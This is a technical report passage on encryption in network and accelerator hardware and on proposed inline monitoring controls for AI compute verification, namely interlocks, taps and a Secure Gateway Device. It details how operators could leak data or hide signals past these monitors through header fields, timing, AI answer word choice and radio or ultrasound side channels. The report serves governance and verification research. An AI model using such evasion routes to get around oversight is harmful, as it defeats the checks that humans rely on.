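The packet number lets the receiver reject old frames that an attacker has recorded and resent. Together with the channel identifier, it also forms the initialization vector (IV), a 12-byte value that must never repeat under the same key. A four-byte packet number has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a 400 Gb/s link full of the shortest frames would use up in ten seconds. A 2013 amendment allows longer numbers, according to *802.1AE*, IEEE's page on the standard's history. A 2023 amendment adds privacy protection against the kind of traffic analysis described earlier.

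### Why AES-GCM is fast

MACsec encrypts with AES-GCM, which applies the AES cipher to 16-byte blocks. In an older method called CBC, the sender combines each block of data with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it:

*C*ᵢ = AES(*P*ᵢ ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *P* is the plaintext, *C* is the ciphertext, and ⊕ means exclusive-or, which compares two blocks bit by bit. Encryption of each block can't start until the previous block is finished, so extra circuits don't speed up the encryption of a single packet.

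AES-GCM encrypts a counter instead of the data, and then combines the result with the data:

*C*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ⊕ AES(IV, *i*)

Each block's encryption depends only on its own position, so many circuits can work on one packet at once. A circuit that finishes one 128-bit block per cycle at 1 GHz encrypts 128 Gb/s, and seven in parallel can handle an 800 Gb/s link.

The check value looks harder to divide up. The sender starts from zero, combines the running total with the next block *B*ᵢ, and multiplies by a secret value *H* that it derives from the key:

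*X*ᵢ = (*X*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *B*ᵢ) · *H*

For three blocks, this expands to *B*₁*H*³ ⊕ *B*₂*H*² ⊕ *B*₃*H*. Circuits that have the powers of *H* ready can compute the three terms separately and combine them at the end. The sender then masks the total with one more encrypted counter block. A design diagram from IEEE (2004) shows that the addresses and the tag also go into this calculation. An attacker can therefore read them but can't change them unnoticed.

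The encryption method that allows this speed is secure only if the sender never reuses an IV with the same key. If two frames share a key and IV, an eavesdropper can exclusive-or their ciphertexts, which cancels out the encryption and leaves the exclusive-or of the two plaintexts.

### Catapult, between the server and the switch

Encrypting in software uses processors that could be doing other work. Google used about 0.7% of its processing power to encrypt and decrypt the messages between its programs, according to *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022).

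Microsoft's Catapult project was an intermediate step between a separate box and a network card. *A Cloud-Scale Acceleration Architecture* (Caulfield, Chung and colleagues, 2016) describes a circuit board with an FPGA, called a "bump in the wire", that went inside each server and was wired between the network card and the switch. The board examined each packet's header, looked up the key if the packet belonged to an encrypted connection, and encrypted or decrypted the packet without involving the server's processor.

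The board encrypted and decrypted traffic at the link's full speed of 40 Gb/s. Caulfield and colleagues estimated that doing the same in software would have taken about five processor cores with AES-GCM, and at least fifteen with an older combination of CBC and a separate authentication code.

With the older method, CBC, encryption took longer on the FPGA than in software: up to 11 microseconds for a 1,500-byte packet, against about 4 on a processor. CBC needs the result of one block before it can encrypt the next, so the FPGA worked on 33 packets in rotation and handled one block of each packet every 33 cycles. A 1,500-byte packet has 94 blocks, so it needed about 3,100 cycles. Caulfield and colleagues report that AES-GCM was much faster on the FPGA, but give no figure.

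The project also produced rare field data on the reliability of inline devices. Microsoft ran 5,760 of the boards for a month, and two failed permanently. That is about two million hours between failures, twice the figure in the earlier example of 100,000 inline devices. Two failures are too few for a firm estimate, however. Stray bit flips were more common. One occurred in an FPGA's configuration every 1,025 machine-days, a rate that would produce almost 100 a day in a fleet of 100,000. The boards scanned for these errors about every 30 seconds and corrected them, but in a security device, a flipped bit could disable a security check until it was corrected.

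Catapult's FPGAs also more than doubled the rate at which a server could rank Bing search results, so encryption alone did not have to justify the cost of the boards.

Microsoft's next design put the FPGA and the network chip on one card. In November 2024 the company announced its own data processing unit, the Azure Boost DPU, which combines networking, storage and security functions in one chip.

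### Into network cards, ports and switches

Mellanox, which NVIDIA later bought, sold a network card with an FPGA added for IPsec. In *Server Encryption With An FPGA Offload Boost*, a Mellanox manager told The Next Platform that customers wanted IPsec on every server but got poor results from software. Later cards had the encryption circuits in the network chip itself. NVIDIA lists encryption at 400 Gb/s for its BlueField-3 processor and 800 Gb/s for BlueField-4. Its ConnectX-9 network card supports IPsec and PSP, a protocol that Google designed for encryption in network cards.

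PSP lets a network card decrypt traffic from many connections without storing a key for each one. Storing a 32-byte key for each of 10 million connections would take 320 megabytes, far more than a card's fastest memory can hold. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, the receiving card instead calculates the key when a packet arrives, using a secret device key and information in the packet. However, anyone who steals the device key can calculate the keys for all the connections that depend on it.

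MACsec moved into PHYs, the chips that turn data into electrical or optical signals at each port. A manufacturer could add encryption to a switch by using a different PHY, without redesigning the main switch chip. In 2022 Microchip announced a PHY that encrypts 1.6 Tb/s. Encryption then moved into the switch chips themselves. Broadcom's Jericho 4, a 51.2 Tb/s chip from 2025, offers MACsec on every port.

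### What a separate box costs

A separate box has to receive each packet and send it out again, which the chips at the ends of the link already do. On Catapult's FPGA, the two 40 Gb/s network interfaces used 14% of the chip and the bridge between them used another 3%, not counting any encryption logic.

Separate boxes would use a lot of power on a switch with many ports. NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 switch chip has 128 ports of 800 Gb/s. The TACLANE chassis with two ES400 modules draws 640 watts to encrypt 800 Gb/s each way, so encrypting every port would take 128 chassis and 82 kilowatts. A commercial box without the military features would probably draw much less, but it would still need two connections for every cable.

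Links between accelerators leave even less room for separate boxes. A Rubin accelerator can send 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink while receiving as much, so encrypting this traffic would require 18 of those chassis at the accelerator's end alone.

The latency budget is also tight. UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, aims for less than 1 microsecond between a request and its response, over cables shorter than 4 meters, according to the UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper* (2025). Two encryptors that each added 250 nanoseconds per pass would use up the whole microsecond, because the request and the response must each pass through both boxes.

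### Which accelerator links are encrypted?

Most of the demand for encrypted accelerator links comes from confidential computing, which lets customers run a program on somebody else's machine without the machine's owner being able to read the data. The chips keep the data in protected memory and encrypt it whenever it leaves. Accelerator links differ in how far this has progressed:

| Link | Encryption | Status |
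|---|---|---|
| PCIe | Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) | In the standard; Blackwell supports it with a compatible CPU and software |
| CXL, a memory-sharing link that runs over PCIe wiring | IDE, from version 2.0 | In the standard since 2020 |
| NVLink on Hopper | None in the eight-GPU mode | Shipping |
| NVLink on Blackwell | In the chips, for up to eight GPUs | Shipping |
| NVLink on Vera Rubin | In the chips, across a rack of 72 GPUs | In production |
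| UALink | UALinkSec | In the specification; circuit designs on sale |
| Ultra Ethernet, for scale-out links | An optional security layer | In the specification since 2025 |

Customers could use eight GPUs together in a protected mode on Hopper, NVIDIA's previous generation, but data crossed NVLink unencrypted, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). NVIDIA attributes this decision to performance. Blackwell has encryption circuits for NVLink, but customers could not use them at first. A user found that NVLink disappeared when confidential computing was on, as described in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The user later confirmed that encryption worked on eight GPUs with a newer driver.

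Vera Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack, including the links between its CPUs and GPUs. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

According to Synopsys' *Securing UALink*, UALink's designers originally left security to other layers and added it in later drafts. Synopsys and Secure-IC both sell ready-made circuit designs for it, and Secure-IC's *UALinkSec ENGINE* runs at up to 800 Gb/s. Chipmakers still have to build these designs into their products.

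### The cost of encryption inside the chip

Blackwell shows how much difference dedicated circuits make, because the systems in recent tests used them for NVLink but encrypted PCIe traffic in software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth for direct transfers by 11–18%. They put the loss for operations that combine data from several GPUs at about 10%, but the speeds in their table imply 13–16%. On PCIe, the usual fast path fell from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, according to Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*

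Small NVLink messages slow down more than large ones. Asad and Grunseid measured a delay of 14.5 microseconds for a short write, up from 3.7. The cipher is probably not the main cause, because Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10–15 microseconds to small exchanges on Blackwell and 9–13 on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink. They attribute most of the delay to setup work in NVIDIA's firmware.

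The effect on AI work depends heavily on the software. These tests compared whole systems with and without confidential computing, so the results include more than link encryption:

| Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, answering requests, well-configured software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, answering requests, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
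| Verma and Drean, training on eight GPUs | 21–30% |
| NVIDIA, answering requests | 1–7.5% |

The last row comes from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells private AI services. Much of the loss with standard software has little to do with the links' bandwidth. Every command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid avoided most of this delay by bundling many commands into one.

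Encryption also stops NVIDIA's own NVLink switches from adding up the GPUs' partial results as the data passes through. On Blackwell, the switch is outside the trusted area and has no keys. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode therefore turns this feature off, and the GPUs add the results themselves. An outside monitor on an encrypted NVLink cable would have no more access to the tensors than the switch does.

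### Whom the buyer has to trust

Buyers can get a separate encryptor from a different company than the one that makes their computers. When encryption is built into the accelerator, the chipmaker provides both. NVIDIA puts a private signing key into each GPU during manufacturing, and the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU signs a report of its firmware and settings so that an outsider can check that it is configured correctly, a process called attestation. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values for checking the report.

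Customers who trust NVIDIA get strong protection against the data center's staff, but those who don't are in much the same position as the customers of Crypto AG, which sold cipher machines it had secretly weakened.

The designers of link encryption treat an unknown device on the cable as an attacker. Nertney and Mandakolathur list interposers, devices inserted into a connection, among the threats that NVIDIA's design should defeat. UALink's white paper, as quoted in GIXtools' *UALink releases inaugural GPU interconnect specification*, describes an adversary who "may have placed a device (e.g., an interposer) to snoop or tamper". A verifier's inline monitor would also be an interposer, so it would need keys from the endpoints to read the data.

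NVIDIA's design has two limits that matter for AI controls. It covers only basic physical attacks, not the sophisticated ones that an owner with a laboratory could attempt. Its confidential mode is also optional. An operator who agreed to monitoring could leave it off, but that would expose the data to anyone else who could reach the cable.

### Where separate boxes survive

Separate encryptors are still on sale, partly because ordinary MACsec protects only one hop. Each switch decrypts the frame and encrypts it again, so whoever owns the switch can read the data. A company that rents a line through somebody else's network needs encryption from one end to the other. In 2017, 11 years after the first version of MACsec, an IEEE amendment defined Ethernet Data Encryption devices for this purpose, which encrypt everything except what the network provider needs to deliver the frames.

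Certification is another reason some buyers still use separate encryptors. The NSA can examine a separate encryptor as a complete device, and an army that buys it can replace its own computers and switches without repeating that examination. The NSA ordered a 400 Gb/s encryptor in 2022, although commercial chips could already encrypt at that speed. Built-in encryption can also be certified, as with the Cisco routers in the FIPS queue, but a FIPS validation covers only the cryptographic module.

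Rival states would have similar reasons to want an independent box on an AI link, since at least one of them would distrust the chipmaker. But the fastest Type 1 encryptor with a public certificate carries 100 Gb/s each way, and a single Rubin accelerator can send 144 times as much over NVLink.

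## How would an inline control on AI accelerator links work, and could existing devices do the job?

An inline control on AI accelerator links could block forbidden traffic or record traffic for a later check. The fastest existing encryptors could probably handle a data center's external connection, and network cards already handle the links between servers. The links inside a rack are so fast that a control there would probably have to be part of the accelerator or its switches.

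### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne call a flexHEG component on the accelerator's main data path an "interlock". All data and instructions must pass through it to enter the accelerator, so it can record or block them. The interlock also shows how data moves between chips, which matters because each accelerator in a forbidden training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

A guarantee processor, a small auditable computer, makes the decisions. Ideally, it controls the encryption circuits and has direct access to a buffer that the traffic passes through. Other hardware moves the data quickly, so auditors have less to check. In a simpler version, the processor can read the buffer but doesn't encrypt anything.

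Petrie and Aarne describe four ways for the processor to check a workload:

- It can keep logs and take memory snapshots at random times, storing a hash of each so that an auditor can later demand the original.
- It can scan code and usage patterns and try to classify the work automatically.
- It can verify a developer's own description of each operation.
- It can let developers use the chip only through a limited programming interface that makes forbidden work impossible or easy to spot.

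They would also like the processor to be able to repeat the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 computing units, which would take about 0.5% of the chip's power. These spot checks would make it harder to lie about a workload, but a processor that can do all this is much harder to analyze completely than an encryptor.

Three guarantee processors from different suppliers could run the same instructions and act on the majority result, so neither side would have to trust a single manufacturer. One faulty processor could not halt the chip by itself, whereas either of two monitors in series can stop the link.

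### The enclosure

The enclosure protects the accelerator and the guarantee processor from tampering. One design embeds a conductive mesh in the walls and measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if somebody cuts or drills through the mesh. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

Charged capacitors could disable the chip after a breach by sending a damaging voltage through it. Manufacturers could add these to existing designs without changing the chip. They could also build in thousands of antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage and leave the chip inoperable. Petrie and Aarne also mention nanothermite, a material that would burn the chip's surface.

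A different approach derives a secret key from the electrical properties of the wall. Breaking the wall changes the key, so the chip can no longer decrypt the firmware it needs. The design requires no battery, but an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a manufacturer's employee, could use it on every chip.

The enclosure also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts for a Blackwell B200. A larger enclosure around a whole server or rack is easier to design, but someone may have to open it for repairs. Using data from a Meta training run, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about 13 failures a year. Some might need only a restart, but the rack would still need spare accelerators to avoid being opened often.

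Petrie and Aarne think nation-states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. When they wrote in 2025, only four devices had the top FIPS 140 rating for physical protection. All four were specialized security hardware, and the same protection would need changes to fit an AI accelerator and allow for its cooling.

### Deciding which chips may communicate

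The interlock could also control the size of a cluster through its encryption keys. Petrie and Aarne call the procedure "encrypted cluster formation":

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its approved recipients. It can use a local list or ask an outside authority, which may also set bandwidth or time limits.
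3. The processor generates a session key for its outgoing data and encrypts a copy for each recipient.
4. Each recipient decrypts its copy, optionally checks that the sender has approval, and loads the key into its decryption circuits.

An accelerator outside the approved group never receives a usable key, so the procedure could limit a training run to a fixed number of chips, much as Weissman and Levin's controller limited communication between computers.

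Each accelerator uses one key for all its recipients because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. Someone who breaks into one recipient can therefore read everything its senders transmit with those keys, and can forge messages from them. Switches that add up partial results would also need keys and flexHEG protection of their own.

### How much computing power would encryption take?

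Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the NVLink traffic of an H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022, would take about 3% of its computing power. They assume 75 operations per byte, about 50 for the AES-256 cipher and 25 for authentication, and divide by the number of 8-bit operations the chip can do each second:

(900 × 10⁹ bytes × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations) ≈ 3.4%

The same method gives 11% for traffic to the chip's memory and 0.5% for PCIe. The published PCIe formula contains the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the correct bandwidth, 128 GB/s, does give 0.5%.

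The 3% is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Petrie and Aarne apply it to computing power, energy and board space, which don't scale together. The chip also reaches its peak speed by multiplying matrices, and the circuits that do this can't perform a cipher's operations at the same rate. Dedicated circuits would be much more efficient. If each encrypts 128 Gb/s, as in the earlier AES-GCM example, 57 of them could handle all of the H100's NVLink traffic.

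The estimate also leaves out delay and lost bandwidth, which Asad and Grunseid measured on Blackwell even with dedicated circuits.

### The speed gap

An H100 has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, or 7.2 Tb/s. Encrypting that much traffic for one GPU would take four and a half of the 1.6 Tb/s TACLANE chassis, or 36 of the fastest encryptors whose certification is public.

| Link | Speed | 1.6 Tb/s chassis | Certified 0.2 Tb/s encryptors |
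|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, one H100 | 7.2 Tb/s | 4.5 | 36 |
| NVLink, one Blackwell GPU | 14.4 Tb/s | 9 | 72 |
| NVLink, one Rubin GPU | 28.8 Tb/s | 18 | 144 |
| PCIe, one H100 | 1.0 Tb/s | 0.6 | 5 |
| One 800 Gb/s network card | 1.6 Tb/s | 1 | 8 |
| Uplink for 200,000 H100s, low estimate | 0.6 Tb/s outward | 1 | 6 |
| The same uplink with 100 times the traffic | 60 Tb/s outward | 75 | 600 |

All the speeds except the uplink speeds count traffic in both directions. The uplink figures come from Cankaya, who calculated the traffic a cluster would produce if it only answered chatbot requests. He allowed for 100 times as much because he had no data on what crosses a data center's boundary.

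Nine chassis would draw 5,760 watts, almost five times as much as the Blackwell GPU they served. A rack of 72 such GPUs would need 648 chassis at the GPUs' end alone. The uplink is much more manageable, since even with the higher estimate, 75 chassis would serve 200,000 GPUs and draw 48 kilowatts in total.

A built-in interlock would avoid the extra boxes but take years to become common. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding one to all leading accelerator designs would take 1–4 years, and that new chips would take another 2.7–3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If chipmakers started in December 2026, the transition would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, which is one reason they also looked for parts that owners could replace.

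### Replacing the network card

The network card is the most promising part to replace. It already sits on the path between servers, often includes a programmable processor and encryption circuits, and in some configurations can read the accelerator's memory directly. Current cards handle 800 Gb/s. Amazon has replaced Nvidia's cards with its own in NVL72 racks, so a third party could build a flexHEG version without redesigning the accelerator.

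However, large cloud companies have their own cards and network software, and Petrie and Aarne expect that replacing these would be possible but costly. Nvidia's current confidential mode also stops other companies' devices from reading the accelerator's memory.

The larger problem is that NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network card. The 72 GPUs in a rack can work together without sending anything through it, and these groups are growing. Cankaya expects a single rack with Nvidia's planned NVL576 system to be able to train a model at the frontier of early 2026. Google's TPU pods already connect more than 9,000 accelerators without traffic leaving the pod. A card could therefore enforce limits on very large clusters but miss a serious training run inside one rack or pod.

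### Copying the traffic instead

A network tap copies traffic so that any decision about it can be made later. On optical fiber, the simplest tap is a splitter, made by fusing two glass fibers so that a fixed share of the light goes to the monitor. It needs no power, has no software, and adds almost no delay.

Cankaya estimates the cost of parts for taps in three places:

| Links | What the tap records | Share of data center cost |
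|---|---|---|
| Outside connection (north-south) | Hashes of all traffic | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network (east-west) | Hashes of all traffic | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between accelerators (east-west) | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

These figures exclude guards and other physical security. The first figure is the most reliable because it has a wide margin. Cankaya prices the parts for a 60 Tb/s uplink at $885,000, while xAI's Colossus 1, a data center with 200,000 GPUs, cost about $9.3 billion.

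An outage could cost far more than the tap hardware. Cankaya prefers active taps for the outside connection because they can remove hidden signals, but an active tap that breaks also cuts the link. He estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs earns $100,000 a day from its answers, although his own figure for its output implies about $67,000. At the higher figure, an outage affecting 200,000 GPUs would lose $885,000, the price of all the tap hardware, in about 16 minutes. An operator would want spare taps and would be tempted to let traffic through unchecked when one failed.

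Links between accelerators carry too much data to record in full. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every optical link and using an optical switch to connect a monitor to one randomly chosen link at a time. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 for each 256-GPU unit. Tensors are distinctive enough that an inspector could check even one against the operator's declared work. If a hidden job produced 1% of the traffic, 300 random samples would probably catch it.

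Splitting the light weakens the signal, and many links have little signal strength to spare. Cankaya expects that diverting 10% of the light would measurably increase failures across a large fleet. Some cheaper fiber links can't work with a splitter at all, so owners would have to replace the optical parts in those links.

The supply of optical switches is another limit. Cankaya's design needs one for every 256 GPUs, or 58,600 to cover his estimate of the world's current AI chips. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast expected just over 50,000 a year by 2029, though later forecasts are higher.

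Inside a rack, NVLink runs over copper, which an optical splitter can't tap. A retimer, a chip that receives and resends the electrical signal, could copy the traffic, but existing ones add about 60 nanoseconds per hop. If every cable had a retimer, a request sent through a switch would cross two of them and the response would cross two more. That would add about 240 nanoseconds, roughly a quarter of UALink's 1-microsecond target.

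Retimer manufacturers would also have to add an output for the copied data. Nvidia could instead build copying into its switches without adding delay, but nobody else could do this. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year to develop before manufacturing could start. If the chips encrypt NVLink themselves, the tap would still need their keys.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The most detailed proposal for the outside connection is Cankaya and colleagues' Secure Gateway Device. It sits between the equipment that decrypts customers' requests and the data center's internal network. It hashes the traffic and removes hidden signals that the hashes wouldn't expose.

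The first kind of hidden signal is in packet headers. When a computer inside the data center opens a connection, it picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, so its choice can carry almost 15 bits. The gateway replaces such values with random ones and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program. It also sets unused padding to zero.

Whoever chose the random values could use them to send a message, so the prover and verifier choose them together. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

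The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes signals in the gaps between them. It then sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate fiber. A splitter gives the prover a copy, so the prover can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The prover's equipment resends the hashes on a fixed schedule to prevent the verifier's processor from signaling through their timing. Another splitter lets the verifier check that nobody has changed the hashes.

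The two sides therefore don't need a chip that both trust. Each can rely on its own processor and monitor the other side's through the splitters, which are simple enough for both to inspect. This avoids one of the hardest problems in certifying equipment for rivals, though each side still has to analyze the whole design.

Even a hash can reveal a token if it covers only that token, because the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens together or hashing many packets at once.

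The prover has to store the original data for as long as the verifier may ask for it. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, that data could reach 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cluster's cost.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how the two sides could check that data without showing it to the verifier. Three small, isolated computer clusters inside the prover's data center would examine the same randomly chosen records. The prover would trust one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last, and the clusters would release a verdict only if all three agreed. Ordinary accelerators would repeat the AI computation without receiving the prover's claimed answer, so they couldn't copy it.

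### What would still leak?

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the remaining leakage for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, with an operator who controls every answer:

| Hidden signal | Rate | Total per day | Time to leak a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in AI answers | 40 Mb/s | 432 GB | 2.3 days |
| Number of packets every 10 ms, on one 100 Gb/s link | 1.9 kb/s | 21 MB | 133 years |
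| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day | 160 bytes | 18 million years |

Almost all the leakage is in the answers. Rounding can make a model's calculations differ slightly each time, so the inspector has to accept answers that don't exactly match the replay. That tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. Exact replays would almost eliminate this leakage. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has released software that makes calculations exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

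The table assumes that the gateway puts connections in a fixed order. Otherwise, an operator who controls all the connections could signal through the order of their packets, potentially at a very high rate. The gateway doesn't limit hidden messages going into the data center, since a customer's request can contain almost anything.

### Sealing the rest of the building

An inline control works only if data can't leave another way. MIRI describes an experiment in which ordinary computer memory sent 300,000 bits per second by radio at very close range and 100,000 through a 15 cm concrete wall. Cankaya, writing a month before MIRI, had listed 1,000 bits per second among the fastest such signals. Purpose-built equipment can be much faster, and one experiment used ultrasound to send 17 million bits per second through about 6 cm of steel. Power cables, cooling water and hidden optical fibers could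 also carry data.

MIRI's example defense puts a metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with radio jammers inside and filters on the power cables. The cooling water falls through open air into a transparent tank, which interrupts sound and electrical signals. A sheet of tempered glass under each rack shatters if somebody drills up from a tunnel. MIRI estimates the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, but expects the parties to an agreement would want to build and attack a prototype first.

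MIRI's analysis uses an example leakage rate of 5 kb/s, which is 8,000 times lower than the 40 Mb/s that could escape through the AI's answers. Until replays become more exact, an operator who wanted to smuggle out data would have little reason to use the slower channel.

### What has anyone built?

There is no public evidence of a working Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation ran at about 39 Mb/s, roughly 15,000 times too slow for even the low estimate of a large cluster's traffic. Dedicated hardware would be much faster, and they expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

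Some parts of an inline control already exist. In 2020, researchers at Rice University built NetWarden, a device that uses a programmable switch to remove hidden signals from packet headers and timing. In his system overview, Cankaya calls it the most advanced device of its kind, but says nobody has yet built one directly into an FPGA's circuits, as he thinks a treaty would probably require. He also lists the gateway's method of cross-checking processors as untested, including how to raise an alarm when they disagree.

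Stock exchanges provide the closest working example of the recording half. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic for regulators. Traders may try to hide their behavior from these devices, but they don't own the devices or the building that houses them.

The flexHEG project has a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use. These measurements could help identify what kind of work a chip is doing, but the prototype isn't an interlock and can't block anything.

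### How the designs do on the five tests

| Test | Interlock | Network card | Optical tap | Secure Gateway Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Yes, if it covers every link | Misses traffic inside the rack | Only on tapped links, often by sampling | For outside traffic, if the building is sealed |
| Tamper-proof | Depends on an unproven enclosure | Needs an enclosure around the server or rack | Needs guards and inspections | Needs guards and inspections, with cross-checks |
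| Verifiable | Possible for keys, hard for workload rules | Hard, unless a small part does the checking | Easy for the splitter, harder for the monitor | Plausible, but connection tables add complexity |
| Keeps up with the link | Only if built in | Yes, at 800 Gb/s | Yes on suitable fiber, not yet on copper | Probably, but untested |
| Stays in service | A failure can stop the accelerator | A failure disconnects the server's link | No powered parts on the link, but a weaker signal | A failure can cut off customers |

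Of these designs, only the interlock could block a forbidden computation inside a rack, but it is also the furthest from deployment. The network card could enforce a simple rule on the links between servers, such as a list of approved partners. Optical taps put the least hardware on the live link, but they can only provide evidence that someone must then act on.

The Secure Gateway Device is the easiest to try with existing parts. However, a secret computation could still get past it if the useful result is very small, such as a password, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend adding taps inside the data center.

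### What US law would require

According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, the Chip Security Act, the US bill closest to these proposals, was still pending at the end of October 2026. It would require location verification for AI chips to help catch smuggling to China and other restricted countries. The leading method measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and trusted servers, which gives the maximum distance the chip could be from them.

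Location verification can show that a chip has left its approved country, but not what it is computing. A location verification requirement would not make anyone install an interlock, a flexHEG network card or a network tap. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.
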